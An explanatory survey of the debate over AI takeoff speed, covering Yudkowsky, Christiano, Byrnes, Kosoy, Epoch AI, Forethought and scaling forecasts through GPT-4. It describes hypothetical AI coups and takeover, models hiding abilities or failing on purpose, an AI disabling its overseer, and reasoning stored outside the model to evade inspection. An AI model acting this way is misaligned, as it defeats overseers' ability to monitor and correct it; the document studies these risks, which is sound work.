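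In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn much faster within a lifetime than evolution changes their genes, but nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. Culture let humans keep that learning and add to it, so their progress was no longer limited to the pace of genetic change. In AI, training directly adjusts the parameters that store what the system has learned, and developers can train each new model on everything people have written, so there is no comparable store of wasted learning to recover. Pope still thought fast progress was possible if AIs did AI research or looked for their own training data.

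This is a serious objection to the human case, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of it in the book's companion. They write that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AIs had some of both from the beginning. They suggest long-term memory and continuous learning as other possible missing pieces. This partly answers Pope, since a language model that discards most of what it works out during use has a bottleneck similar to the chimpanzee's. But developers know about this bottleneck and are working on it, and Christiano expects steady progress under those conditions.

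### A different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might be built on the same principles as the brain, reached Yudkowsky's conclusion for a different reason. In his 2025 series "Foom & Doom", he argued that language models are not the technology that will lead to superintelligence, so their smooth progress is little evidence of what will follow. Language models get most of their ability by imitating text that people wrote, whereas humans invented language, mathematics and industry with nobody to imitate. Byrnes infers that the brain uses a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet reproduced in a machine.

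He expects a new type of AI based on that method to look unimpressive until it is nearly complete. He guesses that once it does anything that resembles general intelligence, it will be 0 to 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence, and that it will need little computing power by today's standards. The takeoff would be sharp even if the AI never improved itself, because the basic method would already be powerful and developers would only have to make it work properly.

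Byrnes's view contradicts the assumption that Christiano called load-bearing, that world-changing AI will come from a crowded field. Many researchers have always doubted that scaling would be enough and have looked for better algorithms, which makes it somewhat less likely that everyone has missed an easy discovery. But Byrnes can reply that they have not yet found the brain's method, so nobody has made the easy improvements that would follow it. Smooth scaling curves cannot refute his view, since he expects them too. A language model that could do everything a scientist does, including founding new fields, would refute it by showing that language models lack nothing essential.

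### What the 2025 book requires

Yudkowsky and Soares say AI will probably cross a critical threshold. They accept that some measures of AI progress have followed a smooth exponential curve, but this does not reassure them, because nobody knows where on such a curve a threshold lies. The next threshold might require a model three or four times larger, or a new design and ten years of research. The size figure is only a loose guide, since GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor and did not lead to an AI takeover.

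Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They say this requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, at whatever speed. It does not require a threshold or an AI that rapidly improves itself, although they consider rapid self-improvement fairly likely. Thresholds matter to them because a threshold makes waiting dangerous. In the book's fictional takeover, an AI called Sable cannot improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, explains that they wrote it this way to show that their argument does not need an intelligence explosion.

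In her September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier was not convinced by the book's argument that people will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence and that work on today's systems will not prepare them for it. She thinks this makes sense only if the dangerous system differs radically from earlier ones, and that the book barely argues that it will. She also recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years in between. In a later reply to critics, she withdrew her claim that the book's argument depends on foom but maintained that it needs some kind of radical discontinuity.

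The defence replied that a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails may teach people something, but does not give them experience with one that can succeed. This is true however slow progress is. Collier answered that AIs could outperform human experts for a long time without being able to defeat everyone, partly because biological engineering needs many slow experiments, and that people's actions during that time would affect the outcome. The book's warning can still hold if takeoff is slow, but its near-certainty that people will fail is much harder to defend if they have years to work with such AIs.

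## The lists of disagreements written in 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky and Christiano each set out their views on AI risk in a numbered list. Readers can compare the lists and consider whether each reason for pessimism still holds if takeoff is gradual.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives 43 points about why artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would kill everyone. He would have counted it a success if an AGI completed one superhuman engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought the field was not on course to manage even that. He still thought researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Without it, he argued, they have to get the methods right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned.

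That point holds at any takeoff speed. But Yudkowsky also argued that work on weaker systems would prepare researchers poorly for that try, and several of his reasons involve a sharp gain in ability.

### The points that rest on a sharp gain

In point 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that fast capability gains are likely and may break many safety properties at once. He cited the timing of human history as evidence. By his reckoning, the rise of modern humans took about 50,000 years, and farming came about 40,000 years in. Contraception, which Soares used as an example of a break with natural selection, came only in a late burst of new technology. Yudkowsky expected AI developers to face many of their problems at about the same time too, with no chance to fix one before the next appeared.

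In points 10 and 12, Yudkowsky argued that developers can train an AI only where its mistakes are survivable, so its good behaviour has to carry over from safe conditions, when it is weak, to dangerous ones, when it is powerful. He called this a drastic shift in distribution, meaning the AI would face situations unlike those it trained on. In points 21 and 22 he added that ability carries over better than good behaviour does, the argument Soares developed in his essay on the sharp left turn.

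Point 13 concerns the order in which alignment problems appear. One such problem is an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look aligned and deceive its programmers. If that problem appears at about the typical time, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence appear only after AIs have begun this deception. Yudkowsky allowed that researchers could provoke later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones and find solutions that still worked on the real versions. Point 14 gives a case he thought especially hard to produce early, because an AI can seriously consider killing its programmers only once it expects to succeed.

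He also assumed a sharp takeoff when he called for a "pivotal act", one large action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, although he said he did not advocate it. He expected five other groups to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the leading group, and he thought no AI weak enough to be safe could stop them.

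### A transition of years, perhaps months

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published on 19 June 2022, lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, the latter mostly without argument. Three of the agreements show how short the gradual takeoff he expected could be. He thought there was a good chance of an abrupt coup, in which AIs permanently disempower humans who have little opportunity to resist. He expected AI to go within years from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognizable, with a real chance that this would take only months. He also expected no strong technical barrier near human level, so AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years.

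His disagreements are about what happens during those years. In disagreement 2 he rejected Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a single AI builds nanotechnology and kills everyone before anybody knows there is a conflict. He argued that such an AI would do this if it magically appeared in the world of 2022, but that by the time anyone can build it, earlier systems will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research. The powerful AI would therefore face a world with far better technology and defences than Yudkowsky's scenario assumes.

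Yudkowsky could answer that the earlier systems might hide what they can do. The reply in disagreement 3 is that training works against this. Developers reward impressive results, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, keeps whatever scores well. Hiding an ability lowers a model's score, so training removes the tendency to hide it. This argument is strongest for abilities that developers train directly, and much weaker for skill at taking over, which no developer is likely to reward.

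In disagreement 4 Christiano repeated that self-improvement has no threshold, and added that AIs would do AI research much as people do. A commenter objected that people have fixed brains, and that even a simple change such as a larger skull would take decades, while AIs could change themselves much faster. Christiano agreed, but thought the right comparison was with people improving AI, which already happens quickly. From that comparison he estimated that further improvements would take months or years, most likely years.

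Disagreement 7 is the most important one for alignment. Christiano expected AIs to generate ideas, spot problems in them and suggest changes well before they could double the speed of AI research. He thought that by the time they could double it, they would also greatly speed up alignment research, so alignment would keep up with self-improvement. He granted that AIs might still fail at alignment, as people had. His argument requires AIs to be about as useful for alignment as for making AI more powerful, and that became one of the main points of dispute.

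In disagreement 9, Christiano wrote that no foreseeable way of building AI needs one big leap from low to high intelligence. He argued that developers can keep training a system as its ability rises, so its good behaviour only has to carry over to a slightly more capable version. In disagreement 10, he called Yudkowsky's expectation of sharp gains probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He found Yudkowsky's specific claims about thresholds even less plausible than the claims about speed.

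Disagreement 15 concerns how early transformative AIs would work. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI could not learn to build nanotechnology through a million failed attempts, so one that builds it must have abilities that extend far beyond its training. Christiano expected developers to train AIs on small tasks that give quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects. These projects would begin with many human workers and become more automated over time. Rohin Shah, who agreed with almost all of Christiano's list, interpreted Yudkowsky's argument differently. He took it to mean that an AI trained only on weak tasks is either too weak to build nanotechnology or has learned the core of general intelligence, in which case it would kill its operators when they asked it to try.

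Shah also persuaded Christiano to withdraw the claim that AIs could make human work on alignment obsolete while they were still worse than people in many ways. Shah thought making human work obsolete was a very high bar. Christiano still expected such AIs to contribute a great deal, but he thought people could contribute too.

### Which disagreements depend on takeoff

In the comments under *AGI Ruin*, one reader wrote that people who agree on takeoff speed hardly disagree about anything else. To test that claim, the table separates disagreements about takeoff from those about alignment. Its numbers refer to items on the two lists.

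| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Type | Depends on takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does ability rise? | Fast gains are likely (15) | Gradually, with training all the way (9, 10) | Takeoff | – |
| What is self-improvement? | One of the ways an AI becomes dangerous (3) | Ordinary research that AIs slowly get better at (4) | Takeoff | – |
| What comes before an AI that can overpower everyone? | Systems too weak to change the outcome (5, 7) | Systems that have already transformed research or done great harm (2) | Takeoff | – |
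| Will good behaviour carry over? | It must survive one drastic shift (10, 12) | It must survive many small ones (9) | Alignment | Largely |
| Can AI help with alignment before it is lethal? | Not enough to matter (7, 30) | Yes, greatly (7) | Alignment | Largely |
| Must one developer carry out a pivotal act? | Yes (6) | No, many smaller contributions add up (5) | Alignment | Largely |
| Can researchers study the problems early? | Many appear only at dangerous levels (13, 14) | Yes, including deception (1, 16) | Alignment | Partly |
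| Does natural selection show what training will do? | Yes, it produced minds with other goals (16) | Weakly, and animal breeding is a better comparison (18) | Alignment | No |
| Can people check an AI's work? | Not work powerful enough to save the world (30) | Usually, since checking is easier than producing (19) | Alignment | Mostly not |
| Will people be able to read a model's thoughts? | Nobody knows how, and knowing would not be enough (25, 26) | Yudkowsky is too pessimistic (14) | Alignment | No |

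The reader's claim is too strong, but it is right about many of the practical questions, including whether a pivotal act is needed. A project would need one if its AI were far stronger than any other in the world and it expected rivals in six months, because it would have to act before they caught up. When many groups have similar AIs and are all improving them, no project has such a lead, and the work of a pivotal act is spread over years of catching failures, keeping the careful projects ahead and making their methods standard.

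Even then, gradual progress might not protect people as Christiano hoped. He expected aligned AIs to use up the "free energy", such as insecure computers, that a misaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Another commenter under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* replied that people might not let them. Defending against self-replicating nanomachines, for example, might require releasing other nanomachines, which would harm wildlife and cross national borders. A misaligned AI would ignore these concerns, so an equally capable defender could still lose.

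Takeoff was also one of the main points of contention within DeepMind's alignment team. Eight members rated Yudkowsky's claims one by one. Victoria Krakovna, a team member who writes online as Vika, published the results on 12 August 2022 and later included them in the collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*. The team agreed most with nine points, disagreed most with four and was most divided on 16. The divided group included four of the seven points that rest most on a sharp gain: problems that appear late, fast gains in ability, ability outrunning alignment, and the lack of a simple core of alignment.

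One team member agreed with the point about fast gains, two mostly agreed and one was unsure. One of the two who mostly agreed added that fast progress need not be discontinuous. The unsure member did not expect fast gains, but accepted that they would break many safety properties if they came. Only one person commented on the claim that high intelligence is a drastic shift, and mostly disagreed because it relied on a sharp left turn. These ratings are only a rough guide to how worried the team was, since people often accepted a statement without accepting as much risk as Yudkowsky inferred from it.

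The team disagreed most strongly with the pivotal act. In the interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, the Sharp Left Turn*, Krakovna called it a very risky idea that assumes there is no other way to stop people from deploying unaligned AGI. She was more hopeful about cooperation, at least between Western companies. She also split the sharp left turn into three claims: ability rises in a rapid transition, alignment methods then stop working, and people cannot intervene effectively. A gradual takeoff contradicts the first claim and gives people more time to intervene, but it does not guarantee that alignment methods keep working.

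### A sudden change in behaviour

One comment on Christiano's list explains how alignment methods could fail without a jump in ability. The commenter accepted that developers can train an AI continuously as it becomes more intelligent, but thought the shift that matters is from cooperation to betrayal. If an AI cooperates while it waits for a chance to betray its developers, as in Yudkowsky's example of concealment, they have no betrayals to train against, however small the steps between models.

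Christiano took up this problem on 11 December 2022 in a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. Alfour thought people were bad at predicting when an AI will start to work in a qualitatively different way. He worried about AIs moving from the laboratory to the outside world. An AI that can take notes on the internet may store part of its thinking there, so tools that look for its thoughts inside the model would miss that part.

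Christiano replied that two of the most important changes are easy to foresee. At some point a coup becomes a good way for an AI to get reward, or a good way for it to pursue aims it has been hiding. He thought researchers could almost certainly study the reward problem in the laboratory beforehand. If hidden aims are a real problem, he put the chance of studying them in advance at more than 50%. He suggested an experiment in which an AI is corrected whenever it tries to cheat, unless it is clever enough to disable its overseer. If the AI behaves well until it reaches that level and then disables the overseer without a failed attempt first, people will have seen the dangerous pattern while it is still harmless.

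Alfour doubted that results like this would persuade anyone. He expected no failed coups in the real world, since an AI would wait until it could succeed. Christiano expected failed coups and thought they would convince the leading companies. He predicted that concern about risk would delay AI by three to six months if the signs were subtle, and by one to two years in the typical case that ended badly. Such a delay matters much more if takeoff lasts three years than if it lasts twenty.

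Christiano and Alfour also argued about using AIs to supervise each other. In Christiano's plan, one AI proposes actions and another helps people judge them. Alfour feared that the planner would find strategies its supervisor could not evaluate. Christiano asked why the planner would generalize to such strategies and the supervisor would not, given that both learn from the same data. Alfour did not find a mechanism that satisfied him, and moved to a different worry, that a well-aligned AI would become part of a larger system that nobody had aligned. Christiano accepted that this was possible in principle, since an AI with only a notepad might disempower everyone without the model itself representing that plan.

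None of this requires a sharp takeoff. Both men could assume that ability rises smoothly and still disagree about whether tests on current systems would show what later ones will do.

### Two smooth curves and a sudden bend

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, wrote the most detailed criticism of Christiano's list. She leans towards Yudkowsky's side and traced disagreements 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10 to the speed of takeoff. She thought human minds have several important properties that current AIs lack, and that finding them would take new ideas, each of which could bring a spurt of progress. For the same reason, she expected AGI to arrive later than either man did.

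Her best argument uses Christiano's own model of growth. He had described progress with the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^2$$

in which ability *x* grows faster the higher it already is, and reaches infinity at a definite date. He had also argued that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, so there is no jump in ability when it overtakes. Kosoy combined the two ideas. Suppose the old method is AI that helps human researchers, and the new one is AI designed specifically to improve itself. In the invented example below, *k* is 0.01 for the old method and 0.1 for the new one.

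| Year | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability with the old method | 5 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 10 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Ability with the new method | 0.9 | 1.7 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

The best available ability never jumps, but in year 10 it starts growing ten times as fast, which moves the explosion from year 20 to year 11. A forecast extrapolated from the best system's performance in year 9 would have been nine years too late. The new method's performance triples between years 5 and 9, so people could notice it before it takes over, but only if they measured it while it was still worse than the old one. Whether anyone would do so depends on whether people invest heavily in every promising method, as Christiano assumes. The example also depends on the new method having a much higher *k*, for which Kosoy offered theoretical reasons but no measurements. Nesov, another commenter,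 thought progress would speed up when AIs can do research on their own.

Kosoy also questioned whether AI would help alignment as much as Christiano expected. She argued that success may be much easier to specify in AI research than in alignment research, which would make it easier to produce training data for AI research. She made a similar objection to his argument about hidden ability. Developers may train an AI on a subject with plenty of data and then use it on one with very little, where it could fail on purpose without training correcting it.

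She agreed with Christiano that Yudkowsky claimed more certainty than his arguments justified, but thought uncertainty was itself a reason for alarm, because a rocket designer who has overlooked something important is much more likely to cause an explosion than to save fuel. Yudkowsky rejected one part of her account, that he hoped to solve alignment on paper. He said theory would not work either, and that humanity should stop and find ways to make people more intelligent before going on.

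### The lists four years later

In the spring of 2026, a writer on the forum LessWrong, who was not an alignment researcher, compared both lists with what had happened since. The writer still accepted most of Yudkowsky's points, but judged that the evidence from those four years favoured Christiano. AI abilities had not jumped sharply, although companies were already using AI heavily in their own research. Developers had only needed to adapt their safety methods from each model to the next, rather than make methods for GPT-3 work on GPT-5.4.

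Disagreement 15 proved especially accurate. When GPT-3 was still the best-known language model, Christiano described companies training models on large numbers of short tasks, and models speeding up software engineering in close collaboration with people. The writer also complained that much of Yudkowsky's argument depended on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", so that no existing model could count against it.

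The strongest objection in the comments was that danger need not rise at the same rate as ability. Even if an AI's ability grows steadily, the danger can stay near zero for years and then climb steeply once the AI can evade its tests. A long run of harmless models is therefore as consistent with this view as with Christiano's. Another commenter was not surprised that AI research had not produced a sharp turn, because people still had to direct it and the models could not judge their own work for long. On this view, the test would come when AIs could do research without people.

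Others questioned the scores. One pointed out that Christiano had lost the bet about the Mathematical Olympiad and reportedly now gave a slow takeoff only a 40% chance. A researcher who had sided with Christiano in 2022 answered that relying on Yudkowsky's earlier writing would have led to bad predictions. The researcher had read it as forecasting an AI that would improve itself within days or months, before anything comparable existed, and had found that completely implausible. Yudkowsky's defenders now said he had merely not ruled that out, and one cited a 2008 paper in which he was noncommittal about speed. If they are right, the gradual progress since 2022 neither refutes him nor counts as something he predicted.

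The longest argument was about whether AI helps alignment first. The LessWrong writer noted that models improve fastest at the skills companies train them for, and companies could train them to catch cheating or review other models' records. A critic replied that progress comes mostly from making models better at everything, and that the extra gains go to tasks whose answers are easy to check. These include software engineering and much of AI research, the tasks a safety researcher would most want to hold back. Another commenter said automated safety research had already produced stronger published results than automated work on capabilities, partly because its experiments need less computing power. The critic did not dispute the results, but denied that they were the kind of work needed to align a superintelligence.

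## The positions that formed after 2022

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI progress would be smooth or include a sudden jump. Several researchers have since split the question in two, treating progress before AI can do AI research without people separately from progress after, because different factors may determine the speed in each period.

### Steady until AI does the research

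Nesov, who had commented on Christiano's 2022 list, held this view. He expected gradual improvement all the way to AGI and then, if people let the AGI carry on, a jump to superintelligence within months. He argued that before AGI, different designs follow similar scaling laws, so developers can make progress only as fast as hardware and investment grow. After AGI, AIs that think much faster than people take over the research and get far more out of the same hardware. On this view, the years of gradual improvement are no evidence against a later jump, because no AI in those years could do research on its own.

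Another commenter doubted that the trend would stay smooth, arguing that scaling laws mostly reflect the training data, so a smooth law for text might not hold for other kinds of data. Nesov granted that a way to generate much better data could break the trend. But he thought such a method would probably also be enough to reach AGI, which would make it harder to stop, as some safety plans require, at an AI that can do research but is not yet far more capable than people.

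In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked through the second stage. They imagined an AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and asked what would follow if the stock of chips never grew. Because training a model takes far more compute than running it, they estimated that the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to many millions within a few years. They guessed that the efficiency of AI software, which had been doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two.

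Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. If each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, the growing AI workforce finishes it sooner and progress accelerates. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. Even a fizzle could be fast, since AI software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year if the first doubling took a month and each later one took 35% longer. They stress that none of this requires a discontinuous jump in ability, only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research.

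People who hold this view are often unsure of its most dramatic version. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) gave about a 50% chance that better software alone would keep progress accelerating. They raised this to 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to 90% if robots build the chip factories too. Much of the probability is therefore on acceleration that needs new hardware, which takes longer and is harder to hide. The figures are rough and apply only if nobody deliberately slows progress.

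*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a much faster takeoff, in which an AI that codes better than any human, an AI that outperforms any human at research, and superintelligence arrive within months of one another. Its forecasters revised their model that December in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). One milestone in the model is the automated coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier one had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI that automates only part of the work. This change also means that progress accelerates less before research is automated.

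This view combines the smooth lead-up Christiano expected with Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, in which each improvement makes more than one further improvement possible. It doesn't need Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees, because it doesn't require a missing ingredient that suddenly produces general intelligence. Christiano's growth model also ended in an explosion, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much AI would change the economy beforehand. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a rapid position in which the acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before much economic deployment. The newer view is closer to Yudkowsky's on this point.

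The old labels fit *AI 2027* badly. The same review suggests that even this scenario may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, because reaching AGI soon does not imply a discontinuity afterwards. By Christiano's test, it would count as fast unless world output had first doubled over four years. Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, called "fast" and "slow" takeoff very unclear concepts in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* and wanted them to carry less weight in AI safety.

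### Growth held back by chips, experiments and adoption

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI will earn most of its money, and have most of its effect, by doing ordinary jobs. They calculated that research and development had produced only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. About half came from giving each worker more capital, such as machines and buildings. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

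They also expected AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it could do all of a researcher's work. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a standard description of a medical scientist's job could be done by abstract reasoning alone. The example applies poorly to AI research, which doesn't involve physical tasks such as handling tissue samples. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think AI may well take over AI research before most other work, because the research is done mainly on computers and has many clear measures of success.

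Erdil and Barnett's argument about chips is stronger. They put the chance of a runaway in software at about 50% if only researchers' effort mattered, and lower once they accounted for the compute that experiments need. When compute runs short, someone has to make more chips, and AI can speed that up only if it has spread through the semiconductor industry and its suppliers. Davidson and colleagues also arrived at 50%, but after allowing for limited compute. Much of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from how much a shortage of experiments would slow research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* later added that a huge automated workforce may need new ways to divide up research before it can benefit from its size.

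Erdil and Barnett expected a "diffuse and salient" takeoff, in which AI spreads through the whole economy and waves of job losses change public opinion well before growth becomes explosive. They advised people to plan for AI to take over jobs across several years or even decades. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work. Yet they thought growth might eventually reach ten times today's rate or higher. Their view matches Christiano's slow takeoff in most respects, but they put less weight on AI research.

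In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect less dramatic change and compare AI to electricity and the internet. They restated their argument in September 2025 in their newsletter of the same name. They argue that a new ability has little effect until somebody builds a product around it, people learn to use the product, and organizations and laws adapt. Each step can happen only so fast. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

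They reject a fast takeoff for the same reason. An AI that improves its own design does not change a hospital's procedures or get a law through parliament by doing so, and they therefore do not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They would keep this view even if AI's abilities kept advancing rapidly, and wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. Their view is therefore hard to test against benchmarks, but they did make two predictions that can be checked. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

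The table sets these views beside those of 2021.

| | Before AI can do AI research | Once it can | Main brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021 | Smooth progress that already transforms the economy | Explosive growth within a few years | Few large, easy gains left in a crowded field |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Little economic effect, with sharp gains in ability likely | Superintelligence, perhaps very soon | None he expected to last |
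| Forethought and the AI Futures Project | Smooth progress | A sharp acceleration, possibly over months | Improvements that get harder to find, and limited compute |
| Erdil and Barnett at Epoch AI | Smooth progress and waves of job losses | Much faster growth, mostly from automating ordinary work | Chips and experiments |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow effects, however fast abilities rise | Still slow effects | Products, habits, organizations and laws |

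The positions in the last two rows differ more than they seem to. In Erdil and Barnett's account, a growing economy buys more chips, so the chip constraint eases as AI spreads. Easing Narayanan and Kapoor's constraints depends on people agreeing to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, while Erdil and Barnett expect AI to eventually outperform people at nearly all economically valuable work.

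### How far the agreement goes

People with opposite expectations now describe the recent past in almost the same words. Chan and colleagues refer to the "rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years". The paper's 22 authors include Davidson and Eth, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which treats the intelligence explosion as a theory that sixty years of effort have failed to confirm, calls progress "rapid but largely continuous".

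The positions that formed after 2022 draw opposite conclusions from the scaling record. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion would be a qualitative change from that record, and that preliminary and partly mixed evidence suggests one is possible. *Humanity in the Age of AI* points out that people, not models, came up with every major new architecture between 2023 and 2025. That evidence comes from a period in which AI did little of the research. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, takes the middle position that AI is improving itself but that this will not lead to a fast takeoff.

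Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that some measures have risen smoothly, and Byrnes accepts this for language models, but none of the three takes it as a sign of a gradual takeoff. Agreement about the record is wide partly because accepting it commits people to little about takeoff speed.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI gets good at programming, then works more independently, and finally does research. Their predictions about what would happen next differed. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, although only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

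Researchers also disagreed about the path to automated research. Those at the leading companies mostly thought incremental improvements would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One company researcher, however, spoke of needing a "quantum leap". Another thought self-improvement was already happening gradually, and that people were wrong to imagine it would begin suddenly. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, some of them chosen because they had published on the subject, so the counts are not a measure of how common each view is in the field.

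A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found that AI researchers' median answers about takeoff were the same in 2023 as in 2016. The median forecast was a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, the median respondent chose "41–60%". GPT-3 and its successors had therefore not changed the median view by 2023. However, the 2023 survey came before reasoning models, and a median near 50% can occur when respondents are split between two confident groups.

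### What earlier writers had predicted

Whether the evidence has changed anyone's mind depends on what they believed before, which is also disputed. Rohin Shah said in 2026 that MIRI's older writing would have led him to bad predictions. He had spent a lot of time on that writing, and around 2018 or 2019 he was already calling its scenario of self-improvement within days or months completely implausible, though he allowed that MIRI might only have declined to rule it out.

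One commenter replied by citing Yudkowsky's 2008 paper "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". In the commenter's reading, its main point about speed was that people must be able to cope with the fastest plausible takeoff. Preparing for a takeoff that fast does not require predicting one. The commenter still thought the paper gave too little attention to slower cases, which may help explain why readers like Shah took the warning for a prediction.

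Yudkowsky's other statements give Shah's reading some support. The range he gave in the debate with Hanson, from hours to years, is too wide to support either side. But in 2021 he guessed that a month, or possibly an hour, would separate an AI that was mediocre at improving itself from one that was great at it. This was a guess about what would happen, not just a possibility he had declined to rule out.

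Chan and colleagues report that by September 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it. If these systems count as mediocre at self-improvement, the month that Yudkowsky guessed would separate mediocre systems from great ones had passed without a great one appearing. He could answer that they do not count while people still direct the research, in which case the steady progress since 2022 has not yet tested his guess.

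## Whether smooth loss means smooth ability: GPT-3 to GPT-4

People on every side of the takeoff dispute accept that the loss of language models has fallen along a predictable curve. They disagree about whether abilities have risen as predictably. If they have, people can anticipate a dangerous ability and prepare for it. If many abilities arrive together at some point on the curve, a company could go from a harmless model to a dangerous one while loss kept falling as predicted.

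### How GPT-3 looked in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano how he would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any measure would capture the change in quality many people said they felt. A week earlier Yudkowsky had written that many abilities seemed to "click" for GPT-3 at the same time. In November he added that a percentage fall in loss gives almost no idea of how far ahead GPT-3 was.

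A calculation from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law supports him on this. A hundred times the compute cuts the loss by about a fifth, for example from 3.0 to 2.4. At a loss of 3.0, a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and at 2.4 the equivalent is 11. These numbers don't show whether the model has learned to add.

Christiano replied that a hundredfold increase in spending is large, so the comparison covered a lot of progress. He also thought GPT-3 was still really dumb. Yudkowsky agreed that it had very few applications, but he thought this was because it was incomplete, like a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is almost worthless because it can't handle the rest. Christiano thought GPT-3's stupidity mattered far more than its incompleteness.

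Christiano felt that GPT-3 didn't really understand what was going on, and he expected this problem to fade as developers added layers and perhaps changed the training objective. Yudkowsky also expected it to fade, but only after a big innovation in design. He thought GPT-3 had memorized a vast number of shallow patterns and lacked a deeper core that straightforward scaling would not supply.

Christiano said that any big break in the trend between model size and performance would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. To forecast scores on a mathematics benchmark, he said he would look at problems across a range of difficulty, because scores on hard problems can stay flat for a while and then rise. OpenAI later took a similar approach with GPT-4.

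### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. The first was of loss. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $C$ is compute and $c$ is the floor that the loss cannot go below. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI extended the curve to predict its final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

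The second forecast was of an ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI found an approximate power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate:

$$-E[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

This smooth law can produce a rapid rise in the pass rate itself. Suppose the left side starts at 4 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The typical pass rate then rises from 2% to 14%, then 37%, then 61%.

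OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

| Quantity | Forecast from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss on OpenAI's code | At most 1/10,000 of the compute | Very accurate |
| HumanEval, third-easiest group | At most 1/1,000 | Very accurate |
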